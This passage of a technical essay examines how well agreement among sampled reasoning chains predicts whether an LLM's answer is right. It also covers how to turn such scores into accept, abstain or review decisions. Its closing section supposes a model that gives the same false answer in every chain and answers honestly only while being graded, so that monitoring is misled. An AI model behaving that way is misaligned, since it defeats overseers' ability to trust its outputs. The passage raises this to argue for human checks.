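When half the answers are right, even a perfect ranking gives a correlation of only 0.87. Ding's correlations correspond to AUROCs of at most 0.62 to 0.72 on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.87 on AIME. Ties, which are common in vote shares, would make the true AUROCs somewhat lower. The audit and the favourable studies therefore have similar results on mathematics and conflict mostly on GPQA.

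Lucky guesses explain some of what is left. On a four-option question, a model that doesn't know the answer is still right a quarter of the time, and no score based on its output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* turns this into a limit. If a model is right with probability a and guesses evenly among the options whenever it doesn't know, it knows a fraction k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers. The AUROC of any score can then be at most

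k/a + ½ × 0.25 (1 − k)/a.

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions, so by this formula more than half of its right answers were guesses, and the limit on its AUROC is 0.735. The actual AUROC of its agreement was 0.605. GPT-4.1 was right 48% of the time in Ding's audit, which gives a limit of 0.82. Its actual AUROC was about 0.62, well below the limit, so guessing is only part of the explanation.

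The share of unanimous answers that are wrong depends on the model's accuracy, even when the AUROC stays the same. For example, a model's chains might be unanimous on 90% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. If it gets half of all questions right, 31% of its unanimous answers are wrong. If it gets 90% right, fewer than 5% are wrong. An error rate of 48% at high agreement is therefore partly a result of testing models on questions they usually fail.

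Ding's main audit did not include models trained to reason, and Ding suggested that such training might make agreement a better guide. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* offers a cleaner test because it uses two Qwen3 models that can each answer with or without reasoning, using the same parameters. The table gives the AUROC of agreement among eight chains.

| Model and benchmarks | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
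|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3-8B, four other benchmarks | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-32B, four other benchmarks | 0.830 | 0.893 |

Agreement was a good signal both with and without reasoning, but slightly worse with it. One likely reason is that reasoning made the wrong answers more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same problem matched with probability 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. The probability was higher with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. It was also higher in all nine combinations where the comparison could be limited to problems on which the model made errors in both modes.

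Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the chains were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over the ten combinations. Unanimous wrong answers are thus a larger share of a much smaller number of errors. This reconciles most of the evidence. A reasoning model's unanimous answers can be right more often mainly because its answers overall are right more often, even if agreement separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

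Even so, a high vote share isn't safe to trust on hard questions. Ding ran 48 GPQA questions on three newer Claude models, which reason internally, with ten samples each. When the vote share was at least 0.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 36% and Claude Haiku 4.5 43%. The samples are small, and some questions may be mislabelled, but these error rates are far too high to treat agreement as proof.

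### Asking a different model

If all the chains share one model's mistake, a model with different training may not make it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with each other and with answers from other models. They measure similarity in meaning, but the method is easiest to follow with exact answers, where two answers either match or don't. Let p(a) be the share of the model's own chains that give the answer a, and qᵢ(a) the share for the i-th of m other models. Then

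disagreement within the model = 1 − Σ_a p(a)²

disagreement across models = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ Σ_a p(a) qᵢ(a).

Suppose a model answers 42 in all ten of its chains, and a second model answers 42 in two of its ten. The disagreement within the first model is 0, so it looks certain, but the disagreement across the two models is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Hamidieh and colleagues call the difference between these two values epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the first model is the right one to trust.

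Their recommended score adds the disagreement within the first model to the gap between that disagreement and the disagreement across models. The within-model disagreement cancels, so the score equals the disagreement across models.

The cross-model score was tested on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no reasoning training. It used two answers from each model, and the comparison used ten answers from one model. The cross-model score had a higher average AUROC on every task. The gain was about 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but small on GSM8K. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

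The gap also helped where vote share fails. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within the model, it was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Hamidieh and colleagues found that it works best when a question has one right answer, because the models that get it right then give the same answer, while those that get it wrong give different ones.

The method can't detect an error that both models make. If the second model also answered 42 every time, the score would be zero whether 42 was right or wrong. Such shared errors are common:

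- Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about 38% expected from how often each used each letter. Claude Haiku 4.5 shared 10 of 15 errors. Claude Opus 4.7 shared 6 of 12, which could be chance.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more often when they have the same developer or architecture, and also when they are more accurate. A pair of closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, where random choice would give 33%.
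- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it sounds, because with four options, 15 random guessers would include a right answer almost 99% of the time.

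Choosing a model that writes differently may help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their responses to open-ended prompts. Texts that share patterns compress better together, and the researchers removed the part of this effect due only to character frequencies. They then measured how much more often than chance each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

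Shared errors exceeded chance by 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns and by 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference, since the excess was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. Even the most different models therefore shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing such models improves a vote. Agreement from a second model is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be, though its disagreement is a useful warning.

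### Several acceptable answers, or several readings

A request to name an animal that lives in the desert has many right answers. If a model knows N of them and picks one at random each time, each answer's vote share will be around 1/N and the entropy around ln N, even though every chain is right. Semantic entropy doesn't help, because it only groups answers that mean the same thing, and "camel" and "scorpion" don't.

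Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions to separate this case from ambiguity. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, the measure Welch and colleagues used, where higher is better.

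| Score | One right answer | Several acceptable answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer text | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every score became less useful when several answers were acceptable, because correct answers looked uncertain. Stated confidence lost the most usefulness on average, but it remained competitive for GPT-4.1.

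Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. The models hardly ever asked for clarification and consistently answered the same reading, so the scores showed less uncertainty than they did for ordinary wrong answers. The earlier ambiguous question, which splits the chains 60 to 40, is therefore a favourable case, because the split reveals the ambiguity. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, whose long chains might mention both readings but could still all answer the same one.

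*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that one should examine the readings of the question directly instead of inferring them from the answers. A common way to measure ambiguity through answers is to clarify the question in each possible way and see how much uncertainty disappears:

ambiguity = H(A | x) − average over readings c of H(A | x, c).

For the question with the 60–40 split, the entropy of the answers is 0.67 nats. Once someone specifies which reading they mean, the model gives one answer with probability 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.06 nats. Ambiguity accounts for about 0.62 of the 0.67 nats, so the right response is to ask the user what they meant.

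The measure fails when different readings of a question don't lead to different answers. If a model gave the same popular guess under both readings, the entropy would be zero before and after clarification, and the question would seem clear. Listing the possible readings would still reveal the ambiguity. When each reading leads to a different answer, counting the answers gives no more information than counting the readings.

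### Routes, cut-off chains and unreadable answers

Scores that compare the reasoning itself produce false alarms when chains reach the same answer by different valid routes. Counting only final answers avoids this problem.

Cut-off chains and parser failures can create apparent disagreement between chains. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* describes a model that seemed to produce 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options. Only four answers remained after the researcher removed responses that matched none of the options. The paper recommends reporting the share of chains with a readable answer, the token limit and the share of cut-off chains separately for each dataset, because an average can hide the dataset where the limit matters.

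### One answer from incompatible reasoning

Chains can also agree on an answer for reasons that can't all be true. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, describe a question asking which city is home to the headquarters of a multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of four chains from a small DeepSeek reasoning model answered New York. One chose a company called Smith & Nance, another connected Smith with the advertising firm Ogilvy, and the third chose the brokerage Smith Barney. The answer was wrong, and the conflicting reasons were a better warning of the error than the vote share of 0.75.

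Their method, RACE, first uses a small trained model to reduce each chain to the steps that lead to its answer. It then adds four scores for the answer under test:

1. how strongly the steps of its chain contradict the other chains, with more weight on the steps that matter most to the answer;
2. how much the final answers vary, measured by a form of semantic entropy called SINdex;
3. how poorly its reasoning predicts the answers of the other chains;
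4. what fraction of the names and other entities in the full reasoning disappear from the shortened version, as a sign of speculation.

The researchers tested RACE on seven reasoning models and four sets of factual questions, with five extra samples per question. Its AUROC was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than that of SINdex alone in 27 of the 28 combinations. For QwQ-32B on HotpotQA, for example, it was 0.81 compared with 0.78. The contradiction score was the most useful part there, and by itself did at least as well as the answers alone for all five models in that comparison.

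Shortening the chains was essential. When the researchers looked for contradictions in the full reasoning texts, the AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.54 to 0.66. A long chain contains abandoned guesses that conflict with other chains but don't affect its own answer. The extra scoring took little time compared with sampling. RACE took 49% longer than producing a single answer, and SINdex took 41% longer.

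These results cover short chains on factual questions. The researchers set a limit of 2,048 tokens and left out answers whose reasoning had not finished within it. The AUROCs combine all questions, so they don't show how often RACE catches an error that every chain agreed on.

Chaudhury and colleagues look for instability in a different way, by having the model judge its own chains. For five chains, each trial picks four pairs that connect them all, and the model chooses the better chain in each pair. A statistical model turns the choices into a share of preference for every chain. After five trials, with 20 comparisons in all, there are two quantities to compute. If π⁽ᵐ⁾ is the list of shares from trial m and π̄ is the average list, then

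ambiguity within trials = average of H(π⁽ᵐ⁾)

instability across trials = H(π̄) − average of H(π⁽ᵐ⁾).

The instability is high when a chain ranks first in one trial and last in the next, even if all five chains gave the same answer. Some of this change in rank must come from comparing different pairs in each trial. But the model's judgments clearly matter, because replacing them with random choices lowered the instability's average AUROC on synthetic arithmetic problems from 0.81 to 0.57.

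In mathematics, instability is associated with lower accuracy and ambiguity with higher accuracy. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500, their correlations with accuracy were −0.37 and 0.42, respectively. A model that rates several of its solutions as equally good may have found several valid ways to solve the problem.

Adding the new signals to answer entropy modestly improved the detection of unreliable questions. On MATH-500, the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.82 to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Under this study's labels, answer entropy misses only questions on which every chain gives the same wrong answer, so the gains come from those questions. Even the best combination of signals closed only 10% to 36% of the gap to a perfect AUROC, depending on the model.

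On HotpotQA, the model gave all five chains similar ratings, whether they were right or wrong. Adding the signals made selective answering worse for the two strongest models. Comparing chains this way therefore seems worth trying for mathematics but not for looking up facts, where the evidence for RACE is stronger.

### Tests for the cause

The same vote share can have several causes, so a useful test changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. For example, if paraphrasing the question changes the majority answer, the original wording was influencing it. If the answer stays the same, the model may still be consistently wrong in a way that no rewording would reveal, so the next step is to check the answer against a second model or a reference source.

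| Pattern | Possible causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| High vote share on a multiple-choice question | The model knows the answer, favours a letter, or remembers the original order | Shuffle the options and count votes by content |
| High vote share on an open question | The answer is right, or every chain has the same false belief or misreading | Paraphrase the question, then ask a model from another developer |
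| Unanimous chains, but a second model disagrees | One model is wrong, or the two read the question differently | Have both restate the question, then check a reference source |
| High vote share with conflicting reasons | The chains guess a popular answer, or there are several valid routes | Read a sample of chains and check the facts they rely on |
| Two or three answers with many votes each | The question is ambiguous, or the model is unsure | Write out each reading and sample new chains for it |
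| Many answers with few votes each | Several answers are acceptable, the model doesn't know, or the parser is failing | Read the extracted answers next to the chains, then check each answer separately |
| Missing answers, mostly from long chains | The token limit is too low | Raise the limit and rerun the whole set |

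## Turning the score into a decision to accept, abstain or send for review

A system that has scored an answer can accept it, abstain by returning no answer, or send the case to a person for review. Choosing between these takes four steps:

1. Collect questions from the intended use, run the full procedure on them and grade the answers.
2. Use some of the graded cases to convert the score into a probability that the answer is right.
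3. Set a threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, and check it on the remaining cases.
4. Monitor the error rate after launch, and start again when the model, the prompt or the kind of question changes.

The graded cases should be a random sample of the questions users will ask, and the grades should apply to the answer the system will return, such as the majority answer from eight chains.

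### Recalibrating the score

Recalibration fits a function that turns scores into probabilities. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))),

where s is the score, often in the form of log-odds, and a and b are the values that best fit the graded answers. With log-odds, a = 0.5 and b = −1 turn a score of 0.99 into 0.79 and a score of 0.9 into 0.52. A unanimous vote has infinite log-odds, so for vote share it is easier to use the share itself as s. A simpler relative, temperature scaling, has only one adjustable number. It flattens or sharpens the model's token probabilities in the same way as the sampling temperature.

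Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of being right. It starts with the fraction of right answers at each score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has the lower fraction. Suppose 20 graded answers have a vote share of 0.6 and 12 are right, while another 20 have a vote share of 0.7 and 11 are right. The method merges the two groups and gives both a probability of 23/40, or 0.575. The result is a step function that can follow any rising curve, but each step needs enough cases to be reliable.

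Ma and colleagues tried these methods on their five models and three sets of mathematical word problems. For the average answer-token probability, isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.064 with isotonic regression and to 0.091 with temperature scaling.

For the same model, 50 graded answers were enough for a large improvement on every dataset. The hardest dataset, GSMHard, needed the fewest. On the easier ones, a small random sample contains few confident errors, so it is hard to tell how overconfident the model is. Ma and colleagues suggest including more wrong answers in the sample. This requires weighting the cases back to their natural frequency, or the fitted probabilities will be too low.

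Fifty cases are too few to estimate a low error rate reliably. Suppose 30 of them fall in the highest band of scores, where the true error rate is 5%. There is a 21% chance that all 30 are right. Isotonic regression would then give answers in that band a probability of 1 of being correct, and the system would accept them however harmful an error would be.

Recalibration also can't improve the ranking. Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order as long as a is positive, and isotonic regression either keeps the order or creates ties. For example, the answer-token probabilities of Qwen3-8B-Thinking were nearly all close to 1. On GSMHard, isotonic regression cut their ECE from 0.190 to 0.034, probably by giving most answers a probability near the model's overall accuracy of 0.81. Scores that are nearly the same for most answers are little help in choosing which ones to review.

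### Using a calibration on other data or another model

Ma and colleagues also fitted the mapping on one dataset or model and applied it unchanged to another. The table shows how the ECE of the average answer-token probability changed compared with no recalibration. A plus sign means recalibration made the ECE worse. Llama is Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen is Qwen3-4B, without reasoning training.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
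|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

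Llama was right on 35% of GSMHard problems and 82% of GSM8K problems, so a mapping fitted on GSMHard lowers the scores too much for GSM8K. A mapping fitted on GSM8K reduced Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on GSMHard from 0.622 to about 0.41, which is still far too high for anyone to use the scores as probabilities.

The largest calibration failure occurred when the model changed but the questions stayed the same. Using temperature scaling fitted on Qwen raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to about 0.82. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K is also about 0.82, so assigning every answer a probability of zero would give the same ECE.

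A fixed threshold on vote share has the same weakness. In Ding's audit, 36% of GPT-4.1 mini's GPQA answers with a vote share of at least 0.8 were wrong, compared with 48% for the full GPT-4.1. The larger model also reached that threshold more often, so someone who tracked only the percentage of answers accepted would have thought switching to it was an improvement.

### Setting the threshold from costs

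Let E be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and R the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer always corrects a wrong answer. Accepting an answer that is right with probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Reviewing it costs R. Accepting is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)E < R, or

p > 1 − R/E.

If an error is 10 times as bad as a review, the system should accept answers whose probability of being correct is above 0.9. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.99. One system can use both thresholds, accepting an answer with p = 0.95 when a mistake would be a nuisance and sending it for review when a mistake would be serious.

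Suppose a system handles 1,000 questions, with E = 10 and R = 1. Sorting them by score gives a top band of 600 with an error rate of 5%, a middle band of 250 with 30%, and a bottom band of 150 with 60%. Accepting every answer would let through 30 + 75 + 90 = 195 errors.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
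| Accept the top band, review the rest | 400 | 300 | 700 |

Only the top band has an error rate below the 10% break-even point, so the last policy has the lowest cost. Its saving of 300 compared with reviewing everything depends on the 5% estimate. If the top band's error rate were 48%, as it was for GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA, the band would contain 288 errors and the last policy would cost 3,280. Trusting a bad estimate could lose much more than a good one saves, so it is worth grading more cases from the top band than from the others.

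A score that ranks answers poorly may leave no band that is safe to accept. Ding ran a small test of combining several signals for GPT-4.1 mini. When vote share alone decided which answers to accept, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.44. The model is wrong on about half of GPQA questions, so this is only slightly better than accepting answers at random. Combining the signals lowered the error rate to 0.37. With E = 10 and R = 1, such a system would have to send almost everything for review.

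### Guarantees on the error rate

The error rate measured in the top band could be low by luck. A guarantee limits how high the true rate could plausibly be. The calculation is the same as for unanimous chains. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the chance of n accepted answers without an error has to be at most 5% when the rate is 1%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

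Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted answers is below 1% takes 299 accepted answers without an error. If the system accepts 60% of questions, the test needs about 500 questions. A single error raises the requirement to 473 accepted answers. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 accepted answers without an error.

A looser limit takes far fewer cases. Twenty-nine answers without an error are enough to show that the error rate is below 10%, the break-even point in the example. But a band with a true error rate of 5% will usually produce some errors. With five errors, 100 answers are narrowly too few to show that the rate is below 10%, but 200 answers with ten errors are enough.

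The bound holds only for a threshold chosen before looking at the test cases. If someone tries ten thresholds and keeps whichever passes, one may pass by chance. Dividing the permitted 5% risk equally among the ten corrects for this, but each threshold then needs 528 answers without an error. Alternatively, one can test the strictest threshold first, continue to looser ones and stop at the first failure. This keeps the total risk at 5% without dividing it, because the first threshold that is too loose must pass by chance before any looser one is tested.

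### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction gives another kind of guarantee by returning a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose we have 99 graded questions with several chains for each. We record the correct answer's vote share on each question and find the highest cutoff that at least 90 of the 99 shares reach. For a new question, the system returns every answer whose share reaches the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.2, the ten chains that split 6–3–1 between 42, 36 and 40 would give the set {42, 36}.

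The requirement of 90 out of 99 comes from treating the new question as one more draw from the same source. If the new question is equally likely to hold any position when all 100 are ranked by the correct answer's vote share, it is among the 90 highest at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the vote shares are poorly calibrated.

A system could accept an answer when it is the only one in its set, but the 90% guarantee is for all questions together and may not hold for the accepted ones. Suppose 500 of 1,000 questions have a single-answer set, and 100 of those sets miss the right answer, while the other 500 questions' sets all contain it. Then 90% of all sets contain the right answer, as guaranteed, but 20% of the accepted answers are wrong.

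If the right answer appears in none of the chains for ten or more of the 99 graded questions, the cutoff drops to zero and the set has to include answers that no chain gave. On a multiple-choice test, the system could return all the options, but nobody can list every possible answer to an open-ended question. Welch and colleagues note that conformal methods assume a fixed set of possible answers.

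A related method limits the share of all questions that end in an accepted wrong answer. Welch and colleagues use this quantity, called generalized risk, to evaluate their scores. To keep it below a limit α, we choose the lowest threshold at which

(accepted wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and at which every stricter threshold also meets the condition. With 299 graded questions and a limit of 1%, this permits two accepted errors. The guarantee is weaker than the earlier one in two ways. It holds on average over possible sets of graded questions, so a particular set may give a threshold that is too loose. It also limits a smaller number than selective risk. In the example with 1,000 questions, accepting the top band gives a selective risk of 5% but a generalized risk of only 3%, because the 30 errors are divided by all 1,000 questions. A system that accepted just 60 answers and got half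 of them wrong would also have a generalized risk of 3%.

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the graded ones. A model update or a new group of users can break this assumption. Good performance can break it too, because users who see a system handle easy questions well may start to send it harder ones. The top band's true error rate could then rise from 5% towards 48%, with no change in the certificate.

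### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A larger model can replace the human reviewer. Ding simulated this with GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1, starting with a cheap model and sending questions with low agreement to a more expensive one.

| Policy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|
| Always the small model (nano) | 0.30 |
| Always the mid-tier model (mini) | 0.40 |
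| Always the largest model | 0.33 |
| Escalation by low agreement | 0.30–0.36 |
| Random escalation | 0.30–0.34 |
| Perfect routing | 0.44 |

Agreement carried some information, since escalation by agreement reached 0.36 and random escalation reached 0.34. But both were worse than using the mid-tier model for every question. The largest model was less accurate than the mid-tier one, so questions escalated to it tended to get worse answers. Even a perfect router would have gained only four points over the mid-tier model.

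Ding labels these results as GPQA, but they may combine GPQA and AIME. The accuracies are close to the averages over the two benchmarks and well below the GPQA figures elsewhere in the paper, which are about 0.51 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.48 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini did better than GPT-4.1 on both benchmarks, so the conclusion would be the same either way.

The experiment doesn't show that escalation fails when the larger model is better. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies on the escalated questions, escalating one question is worth (p₂ − p₁)E minus the price of the extra chains. Both accuracies have to be measured on graded questions with low agreement, because a model that is better on average may be no better on those.

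A question escalated to a larger model could instead go to a human reviewer. Suppose a larger model raised accuracy in the bottom band of the 1,000-question example from 40% to 60%. Accepting its answers would still cost an average of 4 per question, while review by someone who always finds the right answer would cost 1. The larger model reduces the need for review only if some of its answers are reliable enough to accept.

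### Models that abstain on their own

A model can also abstain without an outside threshold, by replying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, measures how often models do this. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and refusals, so a model that declined every question it couldn't answer would have a rate of zero.

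Current models' rates differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives higher rates for OpenAI's next models, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

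The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For three of the models, the published scores are enough to estimate how many of 100 responses are right, wrong, and refused or partly correct. The last two columns apply the costs from the threshold rule, assuming that a person reviews and corrects every refused or partly correct response at a cost of 1.

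| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Cost if an error costs 10 | Cost if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 70 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 87 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 187 | 51 |

Gemini 4 Argon answers the fewest questions correctly of the three, yet it has the lowest total cost when an error costs ten times as much as a review, and the highest when an error costs twice as much. No single rate of abstention suits every use, and a model's own refusals amount to a threshold that its developer chose without knowing the user's costs.

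If a model guesses on half the questions it can't answer, the user needs to set a threshold for accepting its answers, such as a minimum share of chains that agree on the answer. This should filter out guesses that vary from chain to chain, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many guesses vary this way.

### Reviewers with limited time

Suppose reviewers in the 1,000-question example have time to check only 150 answers, and the system has to accept the rest. The total cost is 1,200 if they review the bottom band, compared with about 1,810 if they choose 150 at random. The score is therefore useful for choosing which answers to review, even when it isn't accurate enough to decide which are safe to accept.

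Reviewing the lowest scores first is best only if reviewers are equally good at every kind of question. The questions that are hardest for the model may also be hardest for people. If reviewers could correct 80% of the errors in the middle band but only 20% in the bottom band, 100 reviews of either band would correct 24 errors in the middle one and 12 in the bottom one.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

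GPQA Diamond shows how hard review can be. Artificial Analysis reports that experts with doctorates answer 65% of its questions correctly, and skilled non-experts with web access answer 34%. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 was right on 48% of GPQA questions, so a non-expert who replaced its answers with their own would probably make the system less accurate. Checking a proposed answer can be easier than finding one, but a reviewer is also tempted to approve whatever looks plausible.

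To include this in the rule, let d be the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong answer and f the chance that they change a right answer to a wrong one. A review is worth its cost when

E[(1 − p)d − p·f] > R.

With E = 10, R = 1, d = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the threshold for accepting an answer falls from 0.90 to 0.85. It makes sense to accept more answers when the reviewers are worse, because a review that corrects fewer errors is less useful.

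Abstention is also useful because reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time, the system would never need both abstention and review, because whichever had the lower loss would be better for every doubtful question. Suppose that abstaining has a loss of 2, for the inconvenience to a user who gets no answer. The table gives the expected loss per question with the fallible reviewers.

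| Band | Accept | Review | Abstain | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, 5% wrong | 0.50 | 1.29 | 2 | Accept |
| Middle, 30% wrong | 3.00 | 1.74 | 2 | Review |
| Bottom, 60% wrong | 6.00 | 2.28 | 2 | Abstain |

In the bottom band, reviewers miss so many errors that giving no answer is slightly better than sending the question for review. That would change if d were 0.9, so d is worth measuring. A simple way is to mix known wrong answers into the normal review queue. If reviewers correct 40 of 50, the estimate of d is 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.89. Mixing in known correct answers gives an estimate of f.

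### Random checks of accepted answers

If reviewers see only the low-scoring cases, nobody finds out when high-scoring answers start to go wrong. These errors also do the most damage, because the system accepts them without review. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time checking a random sample of accepted answers.

A few checks are enough to detect a large rise in the error rate. If the top band's error rate were 48%, ten random checks would find at least three errors 93% of the time. At the expected rate of 5%, this would happen about 1% of the time. In the example, the ten checks cost 10, and an unnoticed rise to 48% would cost 2,580.

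A smaller rise is much harder to detect. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 12%, just past the break-even point. An alarm that sounds at ten errors in 100 checks would detect the rise 77% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm. The loss from such a rise is also smaller, at 420 per 1,000 questions, so spreading the checks over several weeks may be adequate.

The person doing a random check should answer the question or consult a source before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise the check may only measure how persuasive the answer is. This matters more for a reasoning model, because a long and fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

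The checks also supply new cases for recalibration, but these need to be weighted to correct for how they were sampled. If people grade every low-scoring case and one in twenty accepted answers, each graded accepted answer should count twenty times. Without the weights, the sample would consist mostly of low-scoring cases, and because Platt scaling fits one curve to all the cases, its estimates for the accepted answers could be poor.

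The share of accepted answers, the average vote share and the number of unreadable answers can all be tracked without grading, and a sudden shift in any of them is a reason to grade a new sample. Steady values are only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the error rate in a score band can change while the scores stay the same.

### Agreement is not evidence of honesty

The scores so far are meant to catch mistakes, not to test whether a model is trying to answer correctly. If training had led a model to answer a certain kind of question falsely, it might give the same false answer in every chain, with a vote share of 1 and a semantic entropy of zero. Its stated confidence could be false too. A system that sends questions for review only when the chains disagree would accept these answers.

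Recalibration offers limited protection because it relies on the model behaving the same way on graded questions and in real use. A model that could tell the two apart might answer honestly only while being graded, and the measured error rate would then be wrong for real use. The error rate would also be wrong if graders couldn't recognize false answers, because they would mislabel them.

Random checks of accepted answers are more useful here than any threshold, provided they use real cases and evidence the model didn't supply. They could still miss rare deception. If one accepted answer in 1,000 were deliberately false, 100 random checks would have less than a 10% chance of including one. Where a single false answer could do serious harm, people need to check every answer, whatever its score.
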